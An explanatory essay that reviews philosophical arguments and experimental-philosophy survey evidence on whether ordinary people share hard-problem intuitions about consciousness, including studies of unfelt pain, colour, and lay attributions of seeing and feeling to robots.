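# Are hard-problem intuitions about consciousness universal? The evidence from surveys, children, cultures, languages and history

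## What is a hard-problem intuition, and what would make it universal?

Phenomenal consciousness, which many philosophers call "experience", is the felt side of mental life. When someone burns a hand on a stove, nerves carry signals to the brain, the arm pulls back and the person yelps. The burn also hurts, and that hurting is an example of phenomenal consciousness. Philosophers usually explain the term by saying that there is something it is like to be in such a state, for example to feel a burn or to look at a bright red square. Most would deny that there is anything it is like to believe that Paris is in France while thinking about something else.

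The hard problem of consciousness is to explain how physical processes produce experience, and why they come with any experience at all. David Chalmers introduced the name in a 1995 article, but the puzzle is older, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* treats it as a key element of the mind-body problem. Many philosophers find it obvious that a complete account of the brain would leave experience unexplained. Whether other people find this obvious too is an empirical question, and in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) could point to very little research that tested it directly.

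### The gap, the zombie and Mary

Chalmers contrasts the hard problem with "easy" problems, such as explaining how people learn, remember and report what they see. These are easy only in the sense that scientists know what kind of answer to look for, which is a neural or computational mechanism that performs the function. Explaining the mechanism that pulls a hand off a hot stove seems to leave open the hard problem of why that activity comes with a feeling.

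Philosophers call this apparent shortfall the explanatory gap. Díaz, in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, traces a common illustration to Saul Kripke and Joseph Levine, who compare pain with water. The chemical structure H2O explains why water freezes and boils as it does, and it makes little sense to ask why H2O should come with water. But it does seem to make sense to ask why neural activity should come with pain. The gap leaves open whether pain is brain activity, since someone can believe that it is and still be unable to see why.

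The philosophical zombie is used to argue further that experience is non-physical. *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness* (Frankish, 2022) describes a zombie as an imaginary duplicate of a conscious human, identical down to the molecules, that lacks the subjective feel of experience. It yelps when it touches a hot stove and complains afterwards, but it feels no pain. The argument starts from the premise that one can coherently conceive of such a being, whether or not any exist. The next steps are that if zombies are conceivable, they are possible, and that if they are possible, the physical facts do not guarantee experience, so experience is non-physical. Physicalists, who hold that everything including experience is physical, reject different steps. In a survey of professional philosophers that Chalmers and David Bourget published in 2014, 16% judged zombies inconceivable and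 36% judged them conceivable but not metaphysically possible. The second group accepts the premise but denies that it shows what experience is.

The philosopher Frank Jackson made an argument about knowledge instead. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. One day she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson argued that she then learns what it is like to see red and, since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical. Many physicalists reply that Mary has only gained a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. Others deny that she gains any new knowledge. Illusionists, who hold that experience as philosophers describe it only seems to exist, can give this second reply.

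### Problem intuitions and their kinds

In 2018 Chalmers turned to the meta-problem of consciousness, the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. It concerns what people say and judge, so it is strictly speaking one of the easy problems, and researchers can work on it without first agreeing on what experience is.

The problem intuitions that need explaining are dispositions to judge that experience cannot be explained by, or is not identical with, anything physical. Chalmers uses "intuition" broadly enough to include conclusions reached by argument, but he cares most about judgments that people make before any philosophical argument. These judgments also matter most for universality, because studying arguments for dualism could well persuade some people to become dualists.

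Hard-problem intuitions differ in content. An epistemic intuition is a judgment that physical facts cannot explain experience, while a metaphysical intuition is a judgment that experience is not physical. Díaz and Chalmers both treat these two as central to the meta-problem. Chalmers also includes judgments about knowledge, such as that Mary learns something or that nobody can know what it is like to be a bat, and judgments about what is possible or conceivable, such as that zombies could exist or that one person's red might be another person's green.

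Chalmers uses the term "distribution intuitions" for judgments about which beings have experience, for example that robots have none. He rightly leaves them outside the central cases of hard-problem intuitions, because a person can be sure that robots feel nothing and that dogs feel a great deal without being puzzled by how a brain produces feeling. Yet when he surveyed the psychological research on consciousness in 2018, the largest part concerned distribution, so much of the evidence that people cite on hard-problem intuitions is indirect.

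### What "universal" could mean

The strongest claim of universality is that everyone has problem intuitions. A weaker one is that most people have them. Another is that most people *would* have them if they understood the question and thought it over.

These claims require different evidence. A single clear-headed person without the intuition refutes the claim about everyone, and an ordinary survey can test the claim about most people. The claim about reflection is much harder to test, because explaining zombies or Mary to someone involves teaching them some philosophy, which may itself produce the reaction the researcher hopes to find. Reflection can also remove the intuition. Someone who feels at first that pain could not be physical may lose that feeling after studying some neuroscience.

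In 2018 Chalmers wrote that problem intuitions are clearly not universal as reflective judgments, since some people reject all of them. In the 2014 survey, 56% of the philosophers endorsed physicalism about the mind and 27% rejected it. But people can reject a claim and still find it intuitive. A physicalist may feel inclined towards dualism but give more weight to scientific considerations, although Chalmers concedes that it is not obvious that every physicalist has this inclination. His working assumption is that the intuitions are widely shared, "or at least that they have a widely shared basis", and he invites cross-cultural, developmental and historical research that might prove him wrong.

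Chalmers gives up the claim that everyone has the intuition and tentatively accepts that most people do. His fallback, that the intuition has a shared basis, is weaker than either claim, because people might have that basis but never report the intuition if their culture or theories overwhelm it. This makes the fallback hard to refute, and it can be tested only to the extent that Chalmers says what the basis should produce. He predicts that judgments about knowledge will be more common than judgments about conceivability, and that the sense that experience is hard to explain will be more common than the belief that it is non-physical. He thinks reactions to the thought experiments about Mary and swapped colours may be particularly robust.

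Chalmers (2020), in *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?*, again defines problem intuitions as dispositions to make certain key judgments. People can be disposed to make a judgment that they have never had occasion to make, so a lack of spontaneous puzzlement is only weak evidence against him. The answers people give when asked are stronger evidence.

Other researchers dispute even the working assumption. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, object to the "we" in "why we think that there is a problem", and Díaz concludes from his own surveys that problem intuitions are not widespread. In *Explaining variation within the meta-problem*, Irvine (2019), who does not think there is a genuine hard problem, recommends treating the possibility that some people lack the intuitions as an equally serious starting point. She also separates having an intuition from giving it weight.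 People drop many intuitions as soon as they remember something relevant, and two people who feel the same brief puzzlement about pain may differ only in whether they think it deserves a theory.

### Innate, cultural or taught

Explanations of where problem intuitions come from fall roughly into three groups. In innate accounts, they come from the way human minds are built. Chalmers leans this way, though he expects cultural and individual factors to contribute a good deal. In the model he finds most promising, people represent their own mental states with concepts that reveal nothing about the underlying mechanisms, so a pain seems to be a simple quality with no parts that physics could describe. An intuition counts as innate if it develops without anyone teaching it, even if it is not present at birth.

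On a cultural account, people absorb hard-problem intuitions from a particular language, religion or intellectual tradition. In *From 'Consciousness' to 'I Think, I Feel, I Know'*, Wierzbicka (2019) argues that "consciousness" and "experience" are untranslatable English words, part of a "conceptual English" that a particular history and culture created. If she is right, English-speaking philosophers may have mistaken a feature of their vocabulary for a feature of the human mind.

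A training account puts the source later still, in the study of philosophy. Sytsma and Fischer (2023), in *‘Experience’, ordinary and philosophical*, describe a version on which philosophers produced the concept of phenomenal consciousness by theorizing and then read it back into ordinary language. Sytsma and Fischer's opponents hold that the existence of experience is too obvious to need an argument. If so, Sytsma and Fischer predict, ordinary people should have noticed it, and ordinary languages should have a word for it.

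The accounts lead to different expectations about who should have the intuitions.

| Origin | Children | Other cultures | Adults with no philosophical training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate | The intuitions develop without teaching, on a similar timetable everywhere | Present across cultures, whatever the local religion or vocabulary | Much the same reactions as philosophers, once they understand the question |
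| Cultural | The intuitions develop as children pick up local language and beliefs | Present in some cultures and periods, weak or absent in others | Reactions like those of other members of their own culture |
| Training | Absent | Absent outside circles that study the relevant arguments | Rare, and more common with more study |

Real data will seldom match one row of the table. Cultures borrow from one another, so agreement between two of them does not prove that the intuition is innate. A difference between philosophers and novices does not prove that training caused it, because people who already find consciousness mysterious may be more likely to study philosophy. A social cause also need not vary between societies. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) attributes the persistence of the hard problem to people's expectation that they or someone else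 could understand them perfectly. That expectation might be as widespread as introspection.

Irvine argues that the more an innate account relies on cognitive machinery that all humans share, the harder it is to explain why some people lack the intuition, unless they perceive or introspect in a radically different way. She finds it more plausible that the difference comes from things that vary naturally, such as styles of thinking, entrenched values and academic commitments. These can be very hard to change, so a person's lifelong conviction that there is a hard problem does not show that the conviction is innate. Her distinction between having an intuition and weighing it also suggests a mixed account, in which most people have a faint problem intuition and philosophers learn to take it seriously.

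### What a survey has to keep apart

To find out which account is right, researchers need to know that they are measuring a problem intuition and not a related belief. Belief in a soul causes the most confusion. A churchgoer who expects her soul to outlive her body may never have wondered why burns hurt, while a neuroscientist who expects nothing to survive death may wonder about it daily. Chalmers notes that researchers studying "intuitive dualism", an untaught tendency to think of minds as separate from bodies, mostly ask about selves, such as whether a self could move into another body or survive the death of its own. Answering yes is evidence of substance dualism, the view that mind and body are different things that could exist without each other, but it is little evidence of whether the same person senses an explanatory gap.

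A person can have a concept of experience without having a hard-problem intuition. A small child who says "it hurts" has some concept of pain but need not find pain mysterious. In *Response to Chalmers’ ‘The Meta-Problem of Consciousness’*, Papineau (2019) finds it highly implausible that the gap between physical and phenomenal concepts explains the problem intuitions. If he is right, merely having both sets of concepts does not make anyone feel a problem. It is more contentious whether someone can have the intuitions without the concept. Díaz remarks that if ordinary people lack the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness, it is hard to see how they could have problem intuitions about it. Chalmers is neutral on whether most people have one general concept that covers both pain and seeing red, but he thinks that many or most have concepts of the particular states, and that the most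 common problem intuitions need only these. For example, a person can wonder whether your green is my red without having a word for what colours and pains have in common.

The lack of such a word is still a practical obstacle. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, points out that people who say a boxer was "knocked unconscious" mean that he was no longer awake and responsive, so people may have that meaning in mind when they answer a questionnaire that uses the word "consciousness". Researchers either ask about a specific state that has an everyday name, usually pain, or ask about several states and check whether people group them as philosophers do.

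This work belongs to experimental philosophy, which uses systematic observation to test empirical claims that arise in philosophy (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen 2026, *Experimental Philosophy*). Jackson, who devised the Mary thought experiment, agreed that it is an empirical question which intuitions people have, but thought philosophers could generally settle it by consulting their own intuitions or trying out cases on their students. Experimental philosophers reply that students hear one another's answers and may defer to the teacher, and that a teacher who expects a certain result tends to see it.

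The most common tool is the vignette study, in which participants read a short story and answer one or more questions about it. Reuter and Sytsma used one to test the claim that a pain cannot exist unfelt. The philosopher Christopher Hill had asked informants how likely it was that an injured soldier who denied being in pain nonetheless had a severe one, and reported that they all tended to dismiss the idea as absurd. Reuter and Sytsma gave 57 people a vignette about soldiers who are seriously injured in battle, show and report no pain during it, and report severe pain afterward. Given two options, 70.2% of participants chose the description of the injured soldier as having a pain during the battle but not feeling it, and the rest chose the one in which he had no pain. The sample was small and the participants had only two options, but Reuter reports majorities of about two-thirds in nearly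 all of the pair's studies on the question. Reuter also reports later work by other researchers in which the answers depended heavily on context. The result is good evidence that Hill's informants were not typical. However, it concerns what people mean by "pain", and someone who believes in unfelt pains may still find felt pains impossible to explain.

The soldier study gave everyone the same story, which is enough to estimate how many people would say a certain thing. Comparing cultures takes what Sytsma and colleagues call a quasi-experiment, because researchers cannot assign people to a culture, and other differences between the groups may account for the result. To test whether a story's wording affects the answers, researchers run a true experiment and randomly assign participants to different versions. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe did this with 41 people, using a story about a universe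 in which earlier events determine everything that happens. Of those asked whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible, 86% said no, compared with 28% of those asked whether a particular man there who had murdered his family was fully responsible.

Wording matters at least as much in questions about zombies. In *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, Chalmers (2022) says he would answer "Yes, of course!" if asked whether a duplicate of himself would be conscious, because it would be in any world much like this one. The zombie argument depends on a different question, whether a physical duplicate *without* consciousness is conceivable. A survey that asked only whether the duplicate would be conscious would count Chalmers as lacking the intuition.

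## Do ordinary people have the philosophers' concept of experience?

Sytsma and Ozdemir doubt that most people find phenomenal consciousness puzzling, because they doubt that most people have the concept. According to Wyrwa's summary of their argument in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (2022), people can find phenomenal consciousness hard to explain only if they have noticed that some mental states feel a certain way. Sytsma and Ozdemir read the survey evidence as indicating that most people have not noticed this. If both premises are true, Chalmers's meta-problem concerns the beliefs of philosophers rather than those of most people.

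The second premise contradicts an assumption many researchers make, which Wyrwa calls the obviousness claim. Wyrwa quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who calls the definition of consciousness as experience "completely obvious", and the philosopher Philip Goff, who writes that almost everyone believes there is something it is like to be a hamster and nothing it is like to be a rock.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. Chalmers replies that separate concepts of pain, of seeing red and so on are enough to raise the problem. Wyrwa sets this reply aside because he is asking about the general concept. But the reply is a good one when the question is who has problem intuitions, so Sytsma and Ozdemir's argument works only if people lack the specific concepts as well.

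### Can people have the concept without a word for it?

Reuter calls the lack of an everyday word for phenomenal consciousness "the problem of a missing folk term". He points out that people mostly talk at a middling level of generality, mentioning dogs and chairs more readily than living beings and artifacts. "Consciousness" is a very general term that covers emotions, bodily sensations and sensory experiences, so one would expect it to be rare in conversation. Here are some of Reuter's word counts from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large collection of texts and transcripts:

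| Level | Mental states | Furniture | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most general | consciousness 21,011 | artifact 3,383 | living being 354 |
| Intermediate | emotion 16,582 | furniture 21,916 | animal 58,376 |
| Everyday | anger 36,471; joy 34,712 | table 216,362; chair 62,840 | dog 98,847; cat 41,763 |

Reuter found that roughly 13,000 of the 21,011 uses of "consciousness" came from academic articles and scientific blogs, and many uses of the word just mean being awake, which helps explain why it seems too common to fit the pattern. He also looked at CHILDES, a database of tens of thousands of conversations between children or adolescents and their caregivers. The children used "hurt" 4,348 times, "angry" 718 times and "itch" 43 times. He found one use of a word like "consciousness", by a nine-year-old reading aloud a story in which a dog checks whether a sick rabbit is still conscious.

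These counts are good evidence that the word belongs mainly to academic English, but poor evidence about whether ordinary people have the concept. "Living being" occurs only 354 times in the same corpus, even though Americans can tell living things from nonliving ones.

Researchers could try a different word in their questionnaires. Chalmers discussed several in 2020, but Reuter thinks that none is an everyday word with the right meaning. "Qualia" and "phenomenality" are technical terms. "Experience" is common, but Sytsma and Fischer found that outside academic writing it mostly refers to knowledge, sources of knowledge or public events, as when a job advertisement asks for five years' experience in sales. Reuter considers "feeling" the most promising candidate, but English speakers do not normally talk about a feeling of red or of middle C. Philosophers' own phrase, "what it is like", uses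 only everyday words, but people asked what it is like to be a nurse would probably talk about pay and night shifts.

### What people say when asked about consciousness

Graziano and Christian, in *Consciousness*, asked 202 adults, 94 of them in the United States and most of the rest in other Western countries, "In your own words, what is consciousness?" The answers averaged 41 words. The researchers sorted the ideas in each answer, and most answers contained more than one idea.

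Most people (89%) described something that takes in or holds information by perceiving, knowing or being aware. A third mentioned making decisions or controlling actions, 19% mentioned being awake or alert, and 10% said something mystical or spiritual. Only 16% mentioned subjective feeling or experience, the category Graziano and Christian consider closest to the philosophers' concept. Nobody mentioned the hard problem or explicitly contrasted processing information with experiencing it.

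The 16% may well be too low. Graziano and Christian caution that many of the people who wrote about awareness or sensory perception may have been trying to describe feeling but lacked the words. If all of them were, the figure would be 74%. That seems too high, since people also use "aware" for simply knowing something, such as that a shop closes at six. We can't tell from the study where between 16% and 74% the true figure lies.

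The participants' silence about the hard problem is weak evidence too, because they were explaining a word, and people who explain a word leave out much of what they believe. Graziano and Christian compare this to defining "dog", where hardly anyone would mention wolves. Participants who were baffled by consciousness had little reason to say so, although one did write about still not fully understanding it after "a lot of psychedelic mushrooms".

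Graziano and Christian asked an open-ended question to avoid teaching participants the concept. If they had first explained that a brain might process information without any experience, participants might have agreed just because the idea sounded clever.

### Pains that nobody feels

Pain should be the easiest case for Chalmers's reply. Everyone has a word for it, and philosophers usually treat it as the clearest example of a state that consists in being felt. Thomas Reid wrote in 1785 that a pain that is not felt "has no existence", and Murat Aydede holds that the dominant ordinary concept of pain also rules out unfelt pain. If the ordinary concept instead allows unfelt pain, people may lack even this specific concept of an experience, or at least may not use "pain" to express it.

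In *Unfelt pain*, Reuter and Sytsma (2018) tested the ordinary concept of pain in 17 studies with more than 1,600 native English speakers. These include the study in which most participants said that a wounded soldier had a pain he did not feel. In another, 47 people read George Orwell's account of being shot by a sniper in the Spanish Civil War. His broken arm began to hurt only some time later, and 83% said that before then there was a pain that Orwell did not feel. Reuter and Sytsma also described badly injured patients who become absorbed in a film or a book and later report that they were not aware of any pain. Of 31 participants, 90.3% said that such a patient still had the pain.

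Painkillers are a harder test, because many people would say that they remove pain. In Reuter and Sytsma's story, a factory worker burns her hand and takes a painkiller at the hospital. When the doctor presses on the hand, she says it does not hurt, but the next morning, after the pill has worn off, she cries out. Among 67 participants, 67.2% said that there was a pain in her hand at the first examination "even though she didn't feel it". Reuter and Sytsma worried that "it" implied a pain that was there to be felt, so they changed the wording to "didn't feel any pain" and gave the story to another 156 people, 70.5% of whom said that there was a pain.

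The majorities are consistent, though making people choose between two answers may have inflated them. When another 42 people read the Orwell passage and answered on a seven-point scale, 59.5% favored the view that there was a pain the person didn't feel.

Reuter, Phillips and Sytsma tested the reverse case, in which someone feels a pain that is not there. Jenny has taken an antidepressant and suddenly feels as if there is a pain in her ankle. Reuter reports that 65% of participants thought it possible that she was only hallucinating the pain. On the philosophers' view, a hallucinated pain makes no sense, because to feel a pain is to have one. Reuter also found that people tend to say they "feel" a mild pain but "have" a severe one, much as they might say that a coat looks blue in poor light but is blue in daylight. He and Sytsma conclude that most people probably think of pain as a condition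 of a body part that the person may or may not perceive.

Other researchers think the word "pain" is too ambiguous to support this conclusion. Borg and colleagues argue that the ordinary concept is "polyeidic", meaning it contains several ideas, and Liu argues that the word has several related senses. Salomons and colleagues found that people's answers depend strongly on the context. A story about a burnt hand may simply bring the bodily sense to mind. VU Amsterdam's *What we communicate when reporting pain*, which describes work by Coninx and colleagues, explains that the ambiguity also matters in hospitals, because a patient who reports pain may mean that her body is hurt, that she feels bad, or both.

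If these critics are right, Aydede is still wrong to think that ordinary people rule out unfelt pains, but the studies give little support to the idea that people have no concept of the feeling. Anyone who says that the soldier has a pain but does not feel it is distinguishing the pain from the feeling, and philosophers are interested in the feeling.

Defenders of the bodily view could reply that "feel" in this sentence means little more than "notice". The painful quality would then belong to the wounded leg, and the brain would only have to detect it. A person who thought of pain this way might never ask why brain activity hurts, because the hurting would seem to be in the leg. Reuter and Sytsma's questions do not separate the two readings of "feel".

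Experts may also have moved away from ordinary usage. In *The History of the Concept of Pain*, Goldberg, Reuter and Sytsma (2022) note that both philosophers and pain scientists now define pain as an experience, and they look in the history of Western medicine for the origins of the experts' disagreement with laypeople.

### Is the red in the tomato or in the mind?

Colour raises a similar difficulty. If redness belongs to the surface of a tomato, seeing the tomato need not involve anything red in the mind, so there may seem to be no inner quality for science to explain. Philosophers disagree about whether colours belong to objects, and the people they have surveyed are also divided.

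Cohen and Nichols told participants about Harry, a human who says that a ripe tomato is red, and Andrew, an alien who looks at the same tomato in good light and says that it is green. Reuter reports that 47% of participants said one of the two was right and 53% said there was no fact of the matter. When the disagreement was about the shape of a CD, 69.1% thought someone was right, compared with 27.5% when it was about the taste of food. Roberts, Andow and Schmidtke criticised the methods and ran their own studies. In the first, 72.3% of participants treated colours as belonging to objects. Adams and Hansen are wary of both results. They think that relying on tomatoes and other dry, middle-sized objects gives a distorted picture, and want researchers to ask about rainbows and mirrors too.

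Even the 53% may have thought that humans and aliens are each entitled to their own colour words, and they did not exactly say that colours are in the mind. Someone who is sure that the tomato itself is red can still wonder why it looks the way it does, so believing that objects are coloured does not rule out a hard-problem intuition.

Dreams may be more informative, since a dreamer can see red when there is no tomato in the room. Reuter cites work by Malle, Ozdemir, and Sytsma and Snater in which people grouped dreaming and vivid imagining more closely with states such as pain than they did ordinary seeing. He suggests that people may well regard seeing colours as an experience, but only when something turns their attention inwards.

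### Do these experiments measure the concept at all?

Wyrwa thinks that the experiments behind Sytsma and Ozdemir's second premise have a validity problem, meaning that the results do not support researchers' interpretation of them. He mainly criticizes research on which mental states people attribute to different beings, including the finding that laypeople say a simple robot sees red but deny that it feels pain. Researchers took this as evidence that laypeople do not class both states as experiences. Wyrwa asks what people would have to do to show that they have the philosophers' concept of experience, and describes two ways of finding out whether they do.

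One approach is to direct participants' attention to the felt side of a mental state in plain language, but nobody has established which plain words do this. Wyrwa's example is the sentence "when you hear your favorite music, its melody makes you feel joy", which might make a reader think of the experience or only of the tune and a tapping foot. More explicit instructions risk teaching participants the concept. Peressini told his participants that conscious humans have an "inner life" and that burglar alarms and bread machines do not, then asked them to sort things into "experiencers" and "non-experiencers". His results suggested that laypeople notice the felt side of experience, but Sytsma objected that participants were using a distinction Peressini had just given them.

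The other way, which Wyrwa prefers, is to leave the concept unmentioned and see whether people sort mental states as philosophers do. Researchers would have to include every kind of state that philosophers count as phenomenal, from pains and emotions to mental images and the sense of self, along with states they count as non-phenomenal. Wyrwa reviewed 16 papers and found that none covered the full range. Covering only pain and seeing red is a serious weakness, because the two share other features that could explain why people group them together. For instance, both usually happen automatically, and both carry information that may matter for survival. Including more kinds of state would leave fewer of these rival explanations.

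Wyrwa concludes that the question is open. That leaves Sytsma and Ozdemir without their second premise, but it doesn't help Koch or Goff, who need evidence that people do have the concept. Failing Wyrwa's proposed test would also be weaker evidence than passing it. Philosophers themselves disagree about whether thoughts have a felt side, and Wyrwa notes that they have not settled whether perception is always conscious, so a layperson might have the philosophers' concept and still sort the cases differently.

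## What mental states do people attribute to robots and chatbots?

Researchers often study how people group mental states by asking them about a robot. Philosophers such as Chalmers class both seeing red and feeling pain as experiences. Someone who agrees and thinks a robot has no experiences should say that it neither sees red nor feels pain. Reuter reasons that if laypeople attribute a whole range of felt states to some beings and deny all of them to others, they probably have an implicit concept of experience, even if they have no word for it.

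It is harder to draw a conclusion when people say that a robot can see but can't feel pain. Someone can have the concept of conscious experience and still think that a being has some experiences and lacks others, as everyone does about people who are blind. People might think that a robot with a camera can see but that only a living body can feel pain.

### Frogs, fetuses and companies

In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a study in which more than 1,200 people compared pairs of characters, judging, for example, whether a frog or a fetus is more capable of feeling hunger. The characters included humans at several stages of life, a dead person, some animals, a robot and God. The questions covered feelings, such as pain, fear and rage, and abilities, such as memory and planning. Reuter reports that when people thought a character could feel hunger and fear, they also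 tended to think it could feel pain and pleasure. Two dimensions, which the researchers called Experience and Agency, accounted for 97% of the variance in the answers.

The Experience dimension looks a lot like the philosophers' concept, and Heather Gray equated the two at a conference that year. But the researchers did not ask about seeing colours, so the study could not show whether people group perception with pain. The dimension may instead reflect which characters people think can suffer. When they asked participants which of two characters it would be more painful to harm, the answers correlated strongly with Experience (0.85) but only weakly with Agency (0.26).

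Later studies found three groups of mental states instead of two. Weisman and colleagues had each participant rate a single being, such as a beetle or a robot, on a long list of states. One group of states included hunger, pain and fear, another included social emotions such as pride and embarrassment, and the third included seeing, remembering and choosing. Malle found much the same structure with simpler questions and a longer list. Reuter thinks people could still have an implicit concept of experience, since they might set emotions apart for being both felt and about something. He is more concerned that people group seeing with remembering and choosing.

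In a 2008 study, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tested their suspicion that people would readily say that a company intends or decides something but not that it feels anything. Participants rated sentences from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). "Acme Corporation intends to release a new product this January" scored 6.3, and a sentence about the company experiencing great joy scored 3.7. To find out whether emotion in general or feeling in particular lowered the score, Knobe and Prinz compared two sentences about regret. The one in which the company "regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, and the one in which it "feels regret" scored 2.8.

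This result may not show that people distinguish feeling from other mental states, because the two sentences also differ in another way. Only the first mentions what the regret is about. Adam Arico varied the two features separately, using sentences about McDonald's and about a man named Donald. Adding the word "feeling" did not change how natural a sentence sounded, but adding "about the court's ruling" changed it substantially. According to Wyrwa's summary, the philosophers Sytsma and Machery objected that participants may only have been judging which activities suit a company, since companies hire people but do not go for walks. Phelan, Arico and Nichols also doubted that people were attributing states to the company rather than to the people who work there. Knobe and Prinz's result is therefore weak evidence for an ordinary concept of experience.

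### A robot that sees red but feels no pain

Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, gave participants a story about either Timmy, an ordinary undergraduate, or Jimmy, a simple robot that does not look human. Timmy and Jimmy perform the same task. In one version, Jimmy has to find the red box among red, blue and green ones and put it in front of the door, and it succeeds. In the other, the red box gives Jimmy an electric shock, and Jimmy does not try to move it again. Participants answered either "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?" on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes").

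Sytsma and Machery recruited participants through a website and divided them into 372 "philosophers" and 231 laypeople. They counted anyone as a philosopher who had some graduate training in the subject or who had completed, or was working towards, an undergraduate major in it. Wyrwa gives the average answers:

| Group | Robot sees red | Robot feels pain | Human sees red | Human feels pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
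| Laypeople | 5.15 | 2.54 | 5.98 | 6.15 |
| Philosophers | 3.48 | 2.02 | 5.90 | 6.44 |

Laypeople tended to say that Jimmy, a robot, saw red but felt no pain. The philosophers' average ratings were below the midpoint for both states, as Sytsma and Machery had predicted. The researchers concluded that laypeople do not think of these states as philosophers do, since laypeople who shared the philosophers' concept would have treated seeing red and feeling pain alike.

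The contrast between the groups is less sharp than this summary makes it seem. The philosophers' mean rating for seeing red, 3.48, was only half a point below "not sure", and their answers varied so much that many of them probably said Jimmy saw red. They also rated seeing red about 1.5 points higher than feeling pain, compared with a difference of 2.6 points among laypeople. If having the concept means treating the two states alike, the philosophers did not fully do so either. Whether philosophical training caused the difference between the groups is a separate question.

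The basic result has held up in later studies. A project that repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy included this one, and again found laypeople more likely than philosophers to say that the robot saw red. Brian Talbot objected that snap judgments about robots are irrelevant to the hard problem and that researchers should want people's considered opinions. Sytsma's *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* describes three studies that he and Machery ran in response. The first included a test of how readily people override a first impression. The second gave people the same test before the story to make them more reflective, and the third used a printout so poor that people had to read it slowly. Most participants still said that the robot saw the colour, and in the first study their answers were unrelated to their test scores.

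Researchers disagree more about why people answer this way. Sytsma and Machery's explanation was valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a mental state is. Pain is unpleasant and seeing red is usually neutral, so people who care mainly about valence would deny that a robot feels pain but accept that it sees red. They tested this with smells. Laypeople were fairly willing to say that Jimmy smelled isoamyl acetate, an unfamiliar chemical (5.31), but were undecided about bananas (4.11) and vomit (4.15). The pattern fits the explanation, although being undecided about whether Jimmy smelled vomit is much weaker than denying that he felt pain. Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan later ran two experiments in which valence made no difference to whether people attributed smells and emotions to a simple robot.

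Sytsma has since replaced the valence account with what he calls the naive account, which combines the bodily view of pain with the view that colours belong to objects. On this account, people say that Jimmy sees red because they think the red is on the box, and they deny that he feels pain because they think a metal arm cannot contain pain. This makes the robot study less informative about the concept of experience, because someone who thinks this about metal will deny that Jimmy feels pain whatever they think about experience in general.

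Another, simpler possibility is that people are just repeating what they have picked up from films about robots. Brian Fiala, Arico and Shaun Nichols point out that Western culture has a platitude that robots cannot feel pain or emotion. Sytsma replies that the platitude does not mention seeing, so it gives people no reason to deny that Jimmy sees red. He is right, but this means that people who rely on the platitude could deny that Jimmy feels pain and still say that he sees red.

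### Does "seeing red" only mean detecting it?

The most prominent response to the robot study, according to Sytsma (2018) in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, is that the word "see" is ambiguous. A person who sees red has a visual experience of red, but a machine that throws out green tomatoes also "sees" colour in the sense that it can tell red from green. Laypeople may have meant only that Jimmy could tell colours apart, as the machine does. They would then agree with philosophers that Jimmy has no experience and disagree only about how to use the word. Bryce Huebner, Fiala, Arico, Nichols, Chalmers and Anthony Peressini have all made versions of this objection.

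Fiala, Arico and Nichols suspected that participants had said Jimmy "saw" green only because the questionnaire gave them no other way to credit him with finding the right box. To test this, they let participants choose as many statements as they liked, including that Jimmy "detected green", "saw green", "located the green box" and "identified the green box". Only 7 of 25 people (28%) chose "saw green" for Jimmy, compared with 16 of 28 (57%) for Timmy.

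Sytsma noticed that 57% is strangely low for an ordinary human who has just picked out a green box, and that only half the participants said that Timmy detected green. He suspected the questionnaire. Two statements were about "green" and the others about "the green box", and "detected" always came before "saw", so participants who took the words as synonyms might have chosen only the first. He ran four studies of his own, with a blue box and only laypeople:

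| Version of the list | Participants | Chose "saw" for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same as the original | 90 | 42% |
| "Saw the blue box" in place of "saw blue" | 100 | slightly more than half |
| "Saw" moved to the top of the list | 85 | a larger majority |
| "Detected" removed | 127 | a majority significantly above chance |

In the last version, participants could have chosen only "located" and "identified", but most chose "saw" as well, so the lack of another word doesn't explain their choice. It is still unclear what they meant by "saw". Because participants could choose several statements, someone who took "saw" to mean "told apart by colour" would naturally choose it along with "identified".

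Sytsma also points out that few participants in the original study said, when explaining their answers, that they had been trying to describe how Jimmy processed information. He also told Huebner that the laypeople's answers did not fall into the two clusters one would expect if some had understood "see" in one sense and some in the other. However, the answers would form only one cluster if nearly everyone took "see" in the detecting sense as soon as they read that Jimmy was a robot.

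Sytsma and Ozdemir ran a cross-cultural extension of the robot study. They kept the original questions and added four conditions, in which participants judged whether the human or the robot was "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain". They hoped that "experiencing" would make participants think about what seeing feels like, even if "see" did not. The new wording made little difference. Reuter reports that average ratings for "experience red" and "see red" did not differ significantly, and Wyrwa reports that people remained reluctant to say that the robot experienced pain.

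The new wording would settle the matter only if ordinary people used "experience" as philosophers do, and Sytsma and Fischer found that they mostly don't. In their original article, Sytsma and Machery had considered asking whether Jimmy experienced red, but decided that the answer would be of little use because in ordinary English an experience is typically something like meeting a bear in the woods. In that sense, people could say that a robot experienced red just because it found a red box.

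Reuter suggests asking about dreamed or hallucinated colours, because "see" can't mean "detect" when there is no coloured object. People group dreams with pain more readily than they group ordinary seeing with pain. This finding favours the critics, although dreams also differ from seeing in other ways, and a robot that dreams is a stranger idea than a robot that sees.

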